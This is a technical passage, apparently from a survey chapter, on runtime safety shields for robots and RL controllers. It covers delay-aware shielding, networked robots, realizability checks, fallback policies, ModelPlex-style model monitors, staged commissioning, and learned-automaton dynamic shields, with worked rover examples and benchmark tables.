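Delay can also make safety impossible, no matter how much room the robot has. Suppose another vehicle chooses one of two lanes and the robot must then move into the other. If the robot has to commit before it sees that choice, neither lane is safe in every case. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proves that a state can be arbitrarily many steps from danger and still have no safe strategy at a given delay. By contrast, extra distance is enough for the rover because braking is safe wherever the wall is.

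### Choosing a corrective action

When a post-shield rejects an action, several safe replacements may remain. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare two ways of choosing among them, both intended to reduce later interventions. One uses a state's controllability, the longest delay at which the controller can still stay safe from that state. The other uses its robustness, the smallest number of steps from that state to an unsafe one. Because the current state is unknown, the shield averages the chosen measure over all the states the robot might be in and picks the action with the highest average.

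The thesis gives an example on a 7-by-9 grid with a delay of one step. The robot was last seen next to a forbidden cell, the action "up" is already queued, and only "up" and "left" are safe next actions. "Left" scores better on controllability, with an average of 74/26 against 73/26 for "up", while "up" scores better on robustness. The averages assume that every possible path is equally likely. This assumption affects the choice between safe actions but not the safety guarantee.

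In the main gridworld test, a robot collected treasures in a grid with dead ends while a simulated child chased it at random. The shield had to prevent collisions whatever the child did. The thesis adds results for a pre-shield. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Worst-case delay (steps) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, robustness | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
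| Treasures, controllability | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Treasures, pre-shield | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Interventions, robustness | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, controllability | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |
| Interventions, pre-shield | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |

With the robustness rule, a delay of three steps reduced the number of treasures by 37% and raised the intervention rate from 4.5% to 6.1% of steps. About half of the loss in treasures occurred with the first step of delay. The shield has to keep the robot away from every cell the child could have reached since the last observation, even though the child usually went elsewhere. Controllability led to fewer interventions at delays of up to two steps but had no advantage at three. It also takes longer to compute for short delays, because the algorithm must also solve the game for longer delays.

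In the driving simulator CARLA, the shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested, with delays of up to 1.5 s and a model that deliberately underestimated braking.

### Shielding a robot controlled over a network

Assuming a fixed worst-case delay suits a wired robot better than one that relies on Wi-Fi, where most messages arrive quickly but a few take much longer. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) considers a robot that sends its sensor data to a remote computer and receives commands back. The robot timestamps each observation, and the remote computer copies the timestamp onto the resulting command. The shield runs on the robot, so it can subtract the timestamp from the current time to calculate exactly how old the observation behind each command is.

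The network model updates this age at each step. If no command arrives, the age grows by one step. If a command arrives that is based on the current observation, the age falls to zero. If the command is based on an older observation, the new age lies between one step and the previous age. The probability of each change depends on the current age, up to a fixed maximum.

Narasimhan and colleagues combine this network model with an MDP of the robot and its surroundings. Each state of the combined MDP contains the last known state, the actions taken since then and the current age. The last known state stays the same while no command arrives. When newer information arrives, the model computes the probability of each possible new state from the actions taken in between.

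The paper counts a combined state as unsafe if its last known state is unsafe. When the age drops by several steps, the model skips the states in between, so it could miss a brief violation, such as the robot coming too close and then moving away. The modeller can prevent this by making unsafe states permanent, as a safety automaton does.

The shield allows an action if the robot could still stay safe with a probability of at least ε after taking it. If no action qualifies, the shield allows only the safest one. As earlier examples showed, a threshold for single actions does not limit the total risk. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore raise ε from 0 towards 1 in small steps, each time computing the probability that the shielded controller stays safe over the whole task. They stop when this probability reaches the target. They prove that this procedure succeeds for any target that some policy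 can achieve. If a person operates the robot remotely, they compute the probability for the riskiest behaviour that the shield would allow.

This adjustment can be coarse. In the earlier four-step example, the risky action has a safety probability of 0.9 at every step. Any threshold up to 0.9 allows it at all four steps, which reduces overall safety to about 66%, while any higher threshold blocks it at all four. To meet a 90% target, the shield would therefore have to block every risky action, whereas a violation budget would permit one.

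The simulated tests used delays of zero to three steps in two tasks. In one, a robot crossed an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. In the other, a car followed a leader and had to stay at least 5 m behind it. Longer delays left fewer starting states from which 95% safety was possible. With the same safety target, longer delays also meant that the grid robot reached the goal less often and ran out of time more often, while the car kept a greater distance. Lowering the target let the robot reach the goal more often, with fewer timeouts, and let the car follow more closely, but it led to more collisions in the grid.

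The researchers also compared a shield that knew the probabilities of different delays with one that knew only the maximum of three steps. The second shield always used information three steps old, even when something newer had arrived. With the first shield, the grid robot reached its goal more often and the car followed more closely. Without delay, the grid had 8,192 states, and computing the safety probabilities took 1.7 s. A constant delay of three steps increased this to 1,024,000 states and 24 minutes, and a variable delay to 1,277,952 states and 66 minutes. All of this computation took place before the robot started moving.

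Narasimhan and colleagues ran a hardware test in which an F1/10th car, a small autonomous race car, followed another while sending laser scans to a remote computer over congested Wi-Fi. It had to stay at least 0.2 m behind the leader. They estimated the delay probabilities from recorded Wi-Fi delays, sorted into 100 ms bins, and set ε directly to 0.95. The car broke the distance rule without a shield but kept it in the recorded runs with either shield. The shielded car's average distance from the leader was below 1.25 m while the delay was under 100 ms and about 1.5 m when the delay rose to around 200 ms.

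The car followed significantly more closely when the shield used the delay probabilities than when it used the maximum delay. This is good evidence that using the probabilities improves efficiency on a physical robot. The evidence for safety is weaker, because the paper shows individual trajectories but does not report a violation rate over many runs.

### Worst delay, likely delay or measured delay

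A shield designed for the worst delay needs only an upper bound on the delay, but it applies the safety margin for that bound at every step. The rover always has to keep a distance of 0.6425 m, even when its latest reading is fresh.

A shield that uses a delay distribution can give the robot more freedom in return for some risk. Suppose the rover's delay is one period in 99% of stops and two in the rest. If the rule allows a 1% chance of collision per stop, the shield can use a distance of 0.5425 m. This depends on the estimated probabilities remaining correct, and a newly crowded Wi-Fi channel could make them wrong within minutes.

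Measuring each delay lets a shield avoid assuming the worst about time that has already passed, but not about time still to come. If sensing and actuation each account for up to one of the rover's two periods, the shield can lower the threshold to 0.5425 m when a reading is fresh, but it must still reserve 0.1 m for the brakes to respond. Narasimhan and colleagues' shield uses the measured age for the past and the distribution for what may happen next.

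The designs also respond differently to a lost message. A worst-case shield stays safe only if its bound allows for the loss. At 1.0 m/s, each consecutive missing reading adds 0.1 m to the rover's threshold, so allowing for one loss raises it to 0.7425 m. Chen and colleagues extend their games to cover messages that arrive out of order and a limited number of losses. If more messages go missing than the design allows, the guarantee no longer holds and, according to the thesis, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

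A delay distribution can treat a lost message as a step at which the information gets older, but its maximum age may be too low to cover a run of losses. If the network loses 5% of messages independently and the rover expects ten per second, a run of three or more losses begins about once every 14 minutes. A model with a maximum age of two steps gives that event a probability of zero. Losses on a busy network also tend to come in bursts, which makes long gaps more frequent.

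If the connection to a remote computer breaks, a shield on the robot that measures the age of its information detects the missing messages at the next control step. For a stationary wall, it can keep subtracting the distance the robot has travelled from the last measured distance and brake in time, however many messages are missing. A moving obstacle might be anywhere in an area that grows until no action is certain to be safe, so the robot has to begin its fallback before then. A shield on the remote computer could not trigger the braking or the fallback, because its commands would have to cross the broken connection.

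## Keeping a safe action available and detecting a wrong model

Before a shield runs on a physical robot, the engineer should check that a safe action will always be available. Once the robot is moving, the shield needs a way to detect that its model is wrong, because safety margins protect the robot only while it behaves as the model allows.

### Realizability

Suppose an engineer writes the rover's shield by hand, without solving a safety game, and its only rule is to reject any action that would bring the rover to the wall within the next control period. If the rover is moving at 1.0 m/s and is 0.08 m from the wall, "forward" would move it 0.1 m in that period and "brake" would move it 0.09 m. The rule rejects both, so the shield has no command to send.

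This rule is satisfiable, because some drives obey it, but it is not realizable. A rule is realizable if the controller can obey it whatever inputs arrive. When there are finitely many states, solving the safety game also determines whether the rule is realizable. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) extends this check to continuous states and actions. In that paper, a shield is proper if it can return a permitted action for every observation and every history it may have stored. Before deployment, a solver checks whether the shield would always have a permitted action even if an opponent chose the observation and history.

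With real-valued variables, such a check may never finish if the rules can refer back to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues rewrite the rules so that the current state and action determine the relevant part of the next state. This guarantees that the check finishes, but it assumes deterministic dynamics, so it leaves out a set of disturbances like the rover's D.

They tested the shield in simulation on a robot that crossed unfamiliar areas using 23 lidar distance readings. Each action was a turn followed by a straight move. The collision rules blocked turns towards nearby obstacles and limited each move to the free distance ahead. The robot had no momentum, so it could avoid a collision by staying still. However, it often moved back and forth without reaching its goal, so they added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. That rule can also forbid staying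 still, which may leave no permitted action.

They ran 500 episodes in each of several settings to measure how often this happened. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse grid of 3 action cells, the shield ran out of actions in 336 episodes. With 30 cells it never did, but the solver showed that situations without a permitted action still existed. From those 500 episodes alone, one could conclude only that the chance of running out was at most about 0.7% per episode, at 95% confidence.

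With a setting that passed the check, the team tested five policies. Four collided in 1–4% of runs without a shield and in none with the collision rules. The fifth had no access to the lidar and collided in 78% of unshielded runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero, but the robot reached its goal in only 40% of runs. The rule against repetition raised that to 47%, and choosing the permitted action closest to the policy's own raised it to 69%. In these last two versions, about 1% of runs ended in a collision. The paper attributes these collisions to the robot's incomplete view and says that more lidar beams could prevent them. Realizability guarantees that the shield always has an action it can permit, but that action can still be unsafe if the observation misses an obstacle.

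The shield must also choose an action in time. On the rover, an action that takes longer than 0.1 s to compute is almost useless. Kim and colleagues give their optimizer a time limit, after which the shield accepts any permitted action from a simpler solver. They list computing time as an open problem.

A shield can also require something physically impossible. Wu, Wang and colleagues give an example from engine control in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. A shield built on true-or-false statements may require the size of an error to be below 0.02 but not below 0.2. Their method finds such contradictions in advance and removes them from the safety game.

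Checking every state for a safe action can be too strict. The rover has no safe action at 1.0 m/s and 0.08 m from the wall, but a correct shield would never have let it reach that state. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their check may reject a shield because of unreachable states. An engineer can exclude those states by assuming that the robot starts in the winning region and behaves as modelled.

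### Outside the winning region

If the model is wrong, the robot can reach the excluded states. In the earlier damp-floor example, with the largest sensor error and no delay, the rover starts braking from 1.0 m/s with 0.3125 m left but decelerates at only 1.5 m/s². After one control period, it has covered 0.0925 m and slowed to 0.85 m/s. It has 0.22 m left but would need 0.226 m to stop at 1.6 m/s², the weakest deceleration in the model.

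The rover has therefore left the winning region while obeying the shield, and the theorem no longer covers any of its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same restriction explicit by defining a perfect safety filter only for states inside the largest safe set and assuming that every training episode starts there. Outside that set, the outcome depends on the fallback policy.

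### Choosing a fallback

For a wheeled robot on level ground, the usual fallback is to stop. Braking is the rover's best action whatever deceleration its brakes achieve, so this choice does not depend on the part of the model that failed. Stopping is less suitable when another vehicle is approaching or the slope is too steep for the brakes to hold. The engineer also has to specify how the robot stops, because a robot arm that locks its joints keeps hold of its load, while one that cuts motor power may drop it.

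A legged robot in mid-stride may fall if it freezes. In a simple model of walking, the body stays at a constant height h above the ground on massless legs. To stop from speed v, the robot has to place a foot v√(h/g) ahead of its body, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a body 0.3 m high moving at 0.5 m/s, this is about 9 cm. If the robot locks its joints before completing that step, it can topple forward.

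Such a robot needs a fallback that returns it to a stable pose, for example by finishing the step and lowering its body with all feet on the ground. The shield has to start this manoeuvre while the robot still has enough time and suitable footholds to complete it. The engineer can program the manoeuvre or train a recovery policy for it, as a later section describes.

When no action is safe, a shield can choose the least unsafe one. If it ranks actions only by the probability of a collision, it may not favor braking. With 0.22 m left at 0.85 m/s on the damp floor, the rover will hit the wall whether or not it brakes, but it will hit at 0.25 m/s if it brakes and at 0.85 m/s if it doesn't. The ranking should therefore include the severity of the harm. It still depends on the model, though, and an error in the model may be the reason no safe action is left.

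### Learned values and simulated fallbacks

A fallback is useful only if the shield starts it early enough. Some filters decide when to start it using a learned safety value, which is a neural network's estimate of how far from danger the robot will stay if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter allows an action if the estimate for the next state is high enough. This takes little computation during operation, but the filter can't correct the network if it overestimates the value in some state.

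A rollout-based filter instead simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback. It allows the action only if the simulated robot obeys the safety rule throughout and ends in a state known to be safe, such as the rover standing still on level ground. If the next proposed action fails the test, the robot carries out the fallback the filter has already checked. The robot therefore always has a safe plan, provided it starts with one and the simulation covers its real behaviour.

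For the rover, the filter simulates one forward step and then braking at 1.6 m/s² until the rover stops. It then adds 0.03 m for sensor error and gets the same threshold as before, 0.4425 m, without computing the winning region. The simulation must continue until the rover stops. After 0.5 s of braking, the rover has covered 0.30 m and is still moving at 0.2 m/s. Ending the simulation there would allow the filter to accept a remaining distance of 0.305 m, although the rover needs 0.3125 m to stop.

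A rollout filter can block safe actions, because it rejects every action from which its particular fallback would fail, even if another manoeuvre would succeed. It is also subject to its simulator's errors, and a single simulation covers only one sequence of disturbances. Even so, in Nguyen and colleagues' small rope-pulling tests, the rollout filter did better than the filter that relied on a learned value.

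### Checking the model at run time

A filter's own simulations cannot show that the robot's brakes have weakened. To detect this, the robot needs a model monitor, a program that compares what the robot just did with what was possible according to the model.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks each transition, which consists of two successive measured states and the command between them. If the model could have produced every transition so far, the safety proof applies to the run up to that point. A transition that the model could not have produced triggers an alarm, even if the robot is still far from danger. According to the paper, simpler checks respond too late. A monitor that waits for the safety rule to fail reports a collision after it has happened. One that checks whether the robot is still in its proved safe region responds only after the robot has left it, when the proof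 no longer shows that the controller can keep the robot safe.

In principle, this check requires a search through everything the model could have done. ModelPlex does that work in advance, using a theorem prover to derive a short arithmetic formula that guarantees a match whenever it is true. For a rover that brakes for a time t and is still moving afterwards, the part of the formula concerning speed would be

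v − 2.2t ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 1.6t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1 s,

where v and v⁺ are the speeds before and after. The time limit matters too: if the computer takes 0.13 s for one cycle, the formula is false and the monitor raises an alarm.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor. The model monitor checks the latest transition. The controller monitor checks a proposed command before it reaches the motors, as a post-shield does, and replaces it if necessary. The prediction monitor checks whether a command would keep the robot in its safe region for one control period even if the robot deviated from the model by a bounded amount. Mitsch and Platzer derived controller monitors automatically for a water tank, a cruise control, a speed-limit system and a ground robot. Each derivation took between 0.3 and 23.4 s, and it happens before operation, so it does not slow the robot down.

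Only the controller monitor always acts before an unsafe command has any effect, because the computer can discard a command but cannot undo the movement it causes. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that a car can detect an error in its acceleration only afterwards, from the change in its speed.

### An alarm that comes too late

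On the damp floor, the rover slows from 1.0 to 0.85 m/s in its first braking period. According to the formula, a deceleration in the assumed range of 1.6 to 2.2 m/s² would have slowed it to between 0.78 and 0.84 m/s, so it braked more weakly than the model allows. This one observation is enough to invalidate the shield's guarantee, which requires every deceleration to lie in the range. It does not prove that the floor has changed, because the 99 recorded stops left up to a 1% chance that the next one would be weaker than 1.6 m/s².

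In the approach described above, the alarm comes when the rover is 0.22 m from the wall. The rover is already braking as hard as it can, but stopping from 0.85 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes 0.24 m, so the alarm, though correct, cannot prevent the collision.

Sensor error delays the alarm further. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.02 m/s, the difference between two readings may be off by up to 0.04 m/s. A measured drop of 0.15 m/s could then come from a true drop of 0.19 m/s, which is well inside the model's range. A monitor that compares only successive readings would therefore accept every braking period of this stop.

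Mitsch and Platzer describe this weakness in their 2018 paper, where small deviations pass each check separately but add up over time. Their improved monitor carries forward the range of true values consistent with all the readings so far. If the rover's speed readings happen to be exact, they show a total drop of 0.75 m/s after five braking periods. The model predicts a drop of at least 0.80 m/s, or 0.76 m/s after subtracting the possible sensor error, so the monitor raises an alarm. In the 0.5 s those five periods last, the rover covers exactly 0.3125 m and reaches the wall as the alarm sounds.

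A prediction monitor can start the fallback earlier, but only for deviations within its bound. If the rover brakes at 1.5 m/s² for one period, it would need about 6 mm more than 0.3125 m at the start of that period to remain in the safe region afterward. If the brakes stay weak until it stops, it needs 21 mm more than 0.3125 m. The engineer can provide this distance by widening D, but no distance is enough if there is no limit on how far the robot may deviate from the model.

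It is better to detect a wrong model where the error can do no harm. The rover can test its brakes by stopping hard on open floor before it approaches the wall. If the test contradicts the model, the rover can reduce its speed or end the run. This helps only if the floor near the wall is similar to the test floor.

Monitors can also raise needless alarms. Braking at 2.3 m/s² would fall outside the assumed range too, even though stronger braking shortens the stop. An engineer can drop the upper limit on deceleration for the wall rule, but should still log such events because they may indicate a wrong load or a faulty sensor.

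### Monitors on a physical robot

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turned ModelPlex monitors into machine code with computer-checked proofs and ran them on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s, with control cycles of 180–220 ms. One controller behaved correctly, while another was designed to jump to full speed near the obstacle. The controller monitor rejected the unsafe command, and the robot switched to its fallback about 4.6 cm from the obstacle and stopped about 2.6 cm from it. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

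The paper's model monitor checks only the inequality that the safety proof needs, so it tolerates harmless differences between the predicted and measured movement and does not raise an alarm for every small sensor error. If it does raise an alarm, the program leaves its verified control loop and the robot can attempt a fallback, but the paper does not guarantee that the fallback will be safe.

The experiment shows that verified monitors can run on inexpensive hardware without stopping the robot unnecessarily far from an obstacle. The paper reports individual runs but no violation rate. Its proof treats sensor readings as exact, although the range sensor could be wrong by 3 cm. In the model, the robot stops instantly, so the team included the real robot's stopping distance of about 2.5 cm in the sensor reading. With the same deceleration, a robot moving at 1 m/s would need about 40 cm to stop,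 so the results do not carry over to higher speeds.

### Several candidate models

A shield can start with several candidate models instead of relying on one until an alarm goes off. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives each candidate its own controller monitor and model monitor. The robot may take only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each action, the algorithm removes every model that the observed transition contradicts.

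Suppose the rover has a dry-floor model with braking between 1.6 and 2.2 m/s² and a damp-floor model with braking between 1.3 and 1.8 m/s². While both models remain possible, the shield uses the weakest braking value, 1.3 m/s², and the threshold at 1.0 m/s is about 0.51 m. A braking test that measures 2.0 m/s² rules out the damp-floor model and lowers the threshold to 0.4425 m. A result of 1.5 m/s² would instead rule out the dry-floor model, and 1.7 m/s² would rule out neither.

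Fulton and Platzer prove that the robot stays safe if the true model is in the starting set. Observations never contradict the true model, so the algorithm never removes it and permits only actions that are safe under it. A second version of the algorithm favours safe actions whose results would distinguish between the remaining models, as the rover's braking test does.

The test used a simulated adaptive cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that relied on a single model. The factor stayed constant within each episode, and the starting set of models contained the true one, as the theorem requires.

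On a physical robot, either condition can fail. If the rover eliminates the damp-floor model in one room and then drives onto a wet patch, its shield no longer has the model it needs. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when a new subtask begins, and the rover could do the same when it enters another room. A test result of 1.2 m/s² would eliminate both models. In the published algorithm, an empty set permits every action, because no model remains to reject one. A hardware implementation should instead treat an empty set as an alarm and start the fallback. The robot then needs a new model, which the next three sections cover.

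### Commissioning the shield

An engineer can introduce the shield on hardware in four stages, each of which exposes different errors. In the first, logged-only stage, the shield records what it would have done but leaves the policy's commands unchanged. The robot needs other protection during this stage, such as an operator with a stop button and a foam block in place of the wall. The log shows how long the shield takes to compute, whether it is ever left with no allowed action, how often it would intervene, and whether ordinary driving contradicts the model. It contains little information about hard braking if the policy rarely brakes hard. Once the policy takes an action that the shield would have blocked, the rest of the log describes a run that would have gone differently with the shield active.

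The shield then takes control at low speed, where mistakes do less damage. Engineers can find a reversed sign, an offset in the range sensor, or a fallback command that never reaches the motors at this stage. At 0.3 m/s, an unmodelled delay of 0.05 s adds 15 mm to the stopping distance, which an engineer can measure. Weak brakes are much harder to notice, because braking at 1.5 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s² adds only 2 mm at this speed, compared with 21 mm at 1.0 m/s. The engineer therefore has to repeat the braking tests on open floor at every higher speed before the rover approaches a wall at that speed.

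Next, the engineer introduces faults, still with a soft obstacle. A test policy can command "forward" at every step, which is a harsher version of Bohrer and colleagues' faulty controller. Scaling the nominal braking command to 75% imitates the damp floor. The engineer can also shift the range readings, delay sensor messages or slow down the computer. For each fault, the log should record which monitor raised an alarm, how long the alarm took, and where the robot stopped. Some faults will trigger an alarm too late, as the damp floor does, and these require a larger margin or a lower speed limit. The tests cover only faults that someone anticipated.

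Full operation exposes the robot to long runs, wear, unfamiliar floors and several small errors at once, which the earlier stages did not. The monitors should stay active, and the engineer should raise the speed limit in steps. An unexplained alarm is a reason to return to the last speed at which the robot matched its model. After a change of tyres, payload or software, the engineer should start again in logged-only mode.

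## Updating the shield by learning an automaton during operation

When a robot's behavior doesn't match any model its engineer prepared, the shield needs a new model. Automata learning can infer a finite-state model from recorded inputs and outputs. The engineer doesn't have to write equations of motion or list the states in advance, and the algorithm can run again whenever the robot records more data.

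In active automata learning, the algorithm chooses input sequences and tries them on the system. Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning*, point out that this requires a reliable way to steer the system into different states, which is often costly for physical machines. Passive learning uses existing records, so it suits a robot doing its normal work.

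### From records to a new shield

Waga and colleagues call their passive method dynamic shielding. It runs alongside reinforcement learning, starts without any model, and repeats five steps.

1. The system records the policy's action, any event it can observe in its surroundings, and the resulting output. In the water tank, the events are the amounts of water flowing in and out. The method treats them as inputs, because it assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
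2. The algorithm arranges the records in a prefix tree. Two episodes share a path from the root until their inputs differ. The tree reproduces the records exactly and predicts nothing else.
3. The RPNI algorithm (regular positive and negative inference) merges states of the tree that appear to behave alike.
4. The algorithm combines the merged model with the safety automaton and solves the resulting safety game.
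5. The new shield replaces the old one, and recording continues.

RPNI may merge two states only if the merged model still reproduces every recorded output. If both states have a recorded transition for the same input, the states that follow must also merge, since the model would otherwise have two next states for one input. If any of these further merges produces contradictory outputs, RPNI undoes all of them, along with the original merge.

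von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe the order in which the algorithm works. It keeps a set of "red" states that it considers distinct, starting with the root. The states one step beyond them are "blue". The algorithm tries to merge each blue state with a red one, and if no red state fits, the blue state becomes red. It stops when only red states remain. RPNI accepts merges greedily and never reconsiders them, because finding an exact solution is NP-hard, as *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) notes.

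Step 5 needs care on a robot. A shield tracks the current state of its automaton, and the new automaton has different states, so the software has to replay all inputs since the start of the run through the new model. The robot might also be outside the new winning region. The simplest approach is to exchange shields between runs, while the robot stands still.

### A merge that prevents a collision

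Consider a simplified rover in a corridor three cells long, with a wall at the end. "Forward" moves it one cell and "brake" keeps it where it is. After each action, a coarse range sensor reports "far", "near" or "hit". The rover starts in the first cell and has made two recorded runs:

- forward (far), forward (near), forward (hit)
- forward (far), brake (far), forward (near)

M (middle) is the state after the first forward step, and N (near) is the state after two forward steps. The second run adds M′, the state after "forward, brake", and N′, the state after "forward, brake, forward".

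RPNI cannot merge M with the start, because "forward" gives "near" from M and "far" from the start. It can merge M′ with M, because "forward" gives "near" from both. This forces N′ to merge with N. The first run ended in a collision when the rover drove forward from N, so the model now predicts that driving forward from N′ will also cause a collision. The shield blocks "forward" in N′, although the rover has never tried it there. Blocking it is correct, because braking did not move the rover.

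*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) describes merging as a way to generalize. Without merging, the prefix tree would have blocked a forward step only after the exact input sequence that had already led to a crash.

### A merge that blocks a safe action

Now suppose the rover can also turn and drive along the wall, and it makes two more runs:

- brake (far)
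- forward (far), forward (near), turn (near), brake (near)

RPNI cannot merge the state after the turn, T, with the start or with M, because "brake" gives "near" in T and "far" in the other two. It then compares T with N. The records contain "forward" and "turn" from N, but only "brake" from T. RPNI accepts the merge because the two states have no recorded input in common that could contradict it. The model now predicts that the rover will hit the wall if it drives forward after turning, so the shield blocks this safe action and prevents the run that would expose the mistake.

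The same records also lead to a dangerous merge. The last run ends just after "brake", and nothing in the records rules out merging its final state with the start. Because T and N are already one state, the model predicts that braking in front of the wall puts the rover back at the start, where driving forward is safe. If the rover drives forward twice, brakes and drives forward again, the shield lets it hit the wall. That collision contradicts the merge, and the next shield blocks the action.

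### Two changes that limit over-blocking

Waga and colleagues first change how the shield treats actions without a recorded outcome. The usual construction treats them as unavailable. After the rover's first two runs, "forward" from N leads to a collision and "brake" from N has no recorded outcome, so N has no safe action. The shield therefore also blocks the forward step from M. The rover can only stay in the middle cell and brake, so it never learns that braking in front of the wall is safe.

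Waga and colleagues add an artificial state that counts as safe forever and direct every missing transition to it. The shield then allows "brake" from N and the forward step from M. It still blocks an action if any recorded event after it led to an unavoidable violation, even if other events are missing from the records.

Galesloot and colleagues' shield does the opposite and usually blocks an action it has no data on. Optimistically allowing such actions lets learning continue, but it also permits a dangerous action until a violation has occurred in the same state or in one that RPNI has merged with it.

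The second change makes merging harder. Two states may merge only if the records contain a shared sequence of inputs and outputs from both that is longer than a threshold:

threshold = min(⌈L_max − L⌉ / L, 5),

where L_max is the longest permitted episode, L is the average length so far, and the brackets mean rounding up. With episodes of at most 100 steps and an average of 20, the threshold is 4, so a merge needs a shared sequence of at least five steps. At an average of 80 it falls to 0.25, and one step is enough. Early in training, crashes cut episodes short and the threshold is high. In a task where reaching the goal also ends an episode, it may stay high even after the robot has learned to avoid crashes.

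With a threshold below 1, the rover's useful merge of M and M′ still happens because they share the sequence "forward (near)", while T and N share no sequence and are not mistakenly merged. With a threshold of 1 or more, neither merge happens, and the shield lets the rover hit the wall from N′. Sequence length is also only a rough measure of evidence. If the rover brakes six times in a row in both N and T, the two states pass even the highest threshold, although braking does not reveal which way the rover is facing.

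An engineer who knows something about the robot can forbid such merges directly. Von Berg and Aichernig give the example of a car alarm whose behaviour depends on whether the car is locked and whether its door is open. Their algorithm can compute both from the inputs, so they allow merges only between states that match on both. The equivalent rule for the rover would allow merges only between states with the same heading.

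### Safety in the limit

Waga and colleagues prove that any policy under the shield obeys the safety rule if the learned model accepts every input sequence that is possible in the real system and gives the same outputs. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee has essentially the same condition, but here an algorithm has to learn such a model from incomplete records.

RPNI is certain to learn a correct model if the records include a characteristic set, a collection of sequences sufficient to identify the system's states and transitions. A dynamic shield may prevent the robot from recording such a set, because it blocks some of the necessary actions. Waga and colleagues therefore make a weaker argument, which assumes that the policy eventually tries every action the shield allows and that the episodes are long enough to reach every state. Under these assumptions, the records will eventually include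 a characteristic set for the part of the system that the shield lets the robot reach, and from then on the shield blocks every unsafe action.

The method therefore assures safety only in the limit. The argument does not establish how many episodes are enough, so an engineer cannot tell whether the robot has completed enough of them. The argument also covers only the actions the shield allows, so it does not guarantee that wrongly blocked actions will become available again.

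### Seven simulated benchmarks

The team compared dynamic shielding with unshielded learning and with safe padding, an earlier method that also needs no prior model. They trained 30 controllers for each method on each of seven simulated benchmarks, 630 in total. Each training run lasted 100,000 to 500,000 steps. They removed all randomness that the shield could not observe as an event, and they sorted continuous measurements into coarse categories. For the self-driving car, the shield received the car's position as a 60-by-60-pixel cell, its heading as one of eight directions, and whether it had just hit a wall.

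The table shows the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour, such as a collision. It also gives the safe rate (the share of 30 test episodes that the best controller from each run completed without undesired behaviour) and the computing time that dynamic shielding added to a run.

| Benchmark | Undesired episodes, unshielded | Undesired episodes, dynamic shield | Safe rate, unshielded | Safe rate, dynamic shield | Extra time (min) |
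|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 177 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70 |
| Gridworld | 6,996 | 5,623 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 73 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 478 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 38 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 5,662 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 154 |
| Sidewalk | 374 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 94 |
| Car racing | 180 | 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81 |

Undesired episodes became rarer in every benchmark. They fell by more than 99% for the taxi and about 77% in car racing, but by only 20% in the gridworld and 12% for the self-driving car. The result for the sidewalk benchmark may be due to chance, because the standard deviation between runs was more than 300 undesired episodes for both methods. Shielded episodes also tended to last longer, so fewer fitted into the fixed number of steps. This does not explain the whole reduction, because the team's plots against the number of episodes show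 a similar advantage for the shield.

A comparison with safe padding suggests that merging states contributes to the improvement. Safe padding also learns a model but never merges states, so what it learns from one crash rarely carries over to another situation. In five of the seven benchmarks, it led to slightly more undesired episodes than learning without a shield. It also classed so many states as unsafe that it often left the policy with no safe action, and the policy then explored as if it had no shield.

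The effect on the finished controller was mixed. The taxi controller's safe rate rose from 0.57 to 1.00, but the gridworld controller's safe rate fell from 0.80 to 0.73 and its average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield generalized too far and blocked exploration that the policy needed.

The extra computing time reached about two and a half hours for the self-driving car. A robot could keep using its old shield while another computer prepares the new one. State merging itself can be quick. Von Berg and Aichernig learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand records in a few minutes on a laptop. Updating a model without starting over would save more time. Dupont published an incremental version of RPNI in 1996, but *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* reports that few researchers have worked on state merging for continuous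 data streams.

The number of violations during learning is a larger obstacle than computing time. A physical robot could not go through the gridworld's 5,623 undesired episodes, and even the taxi's 38 would be expensive. An engineer could keep the robust shield built from the nominal model and allow an action only if both that shield and the learned one permit it. The learned automaton could then add restrictions where the nominal model was wrong, but it could not allow safe actions that the nominal shield blocks unnecessarily.

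### Learning probabilities in rounds

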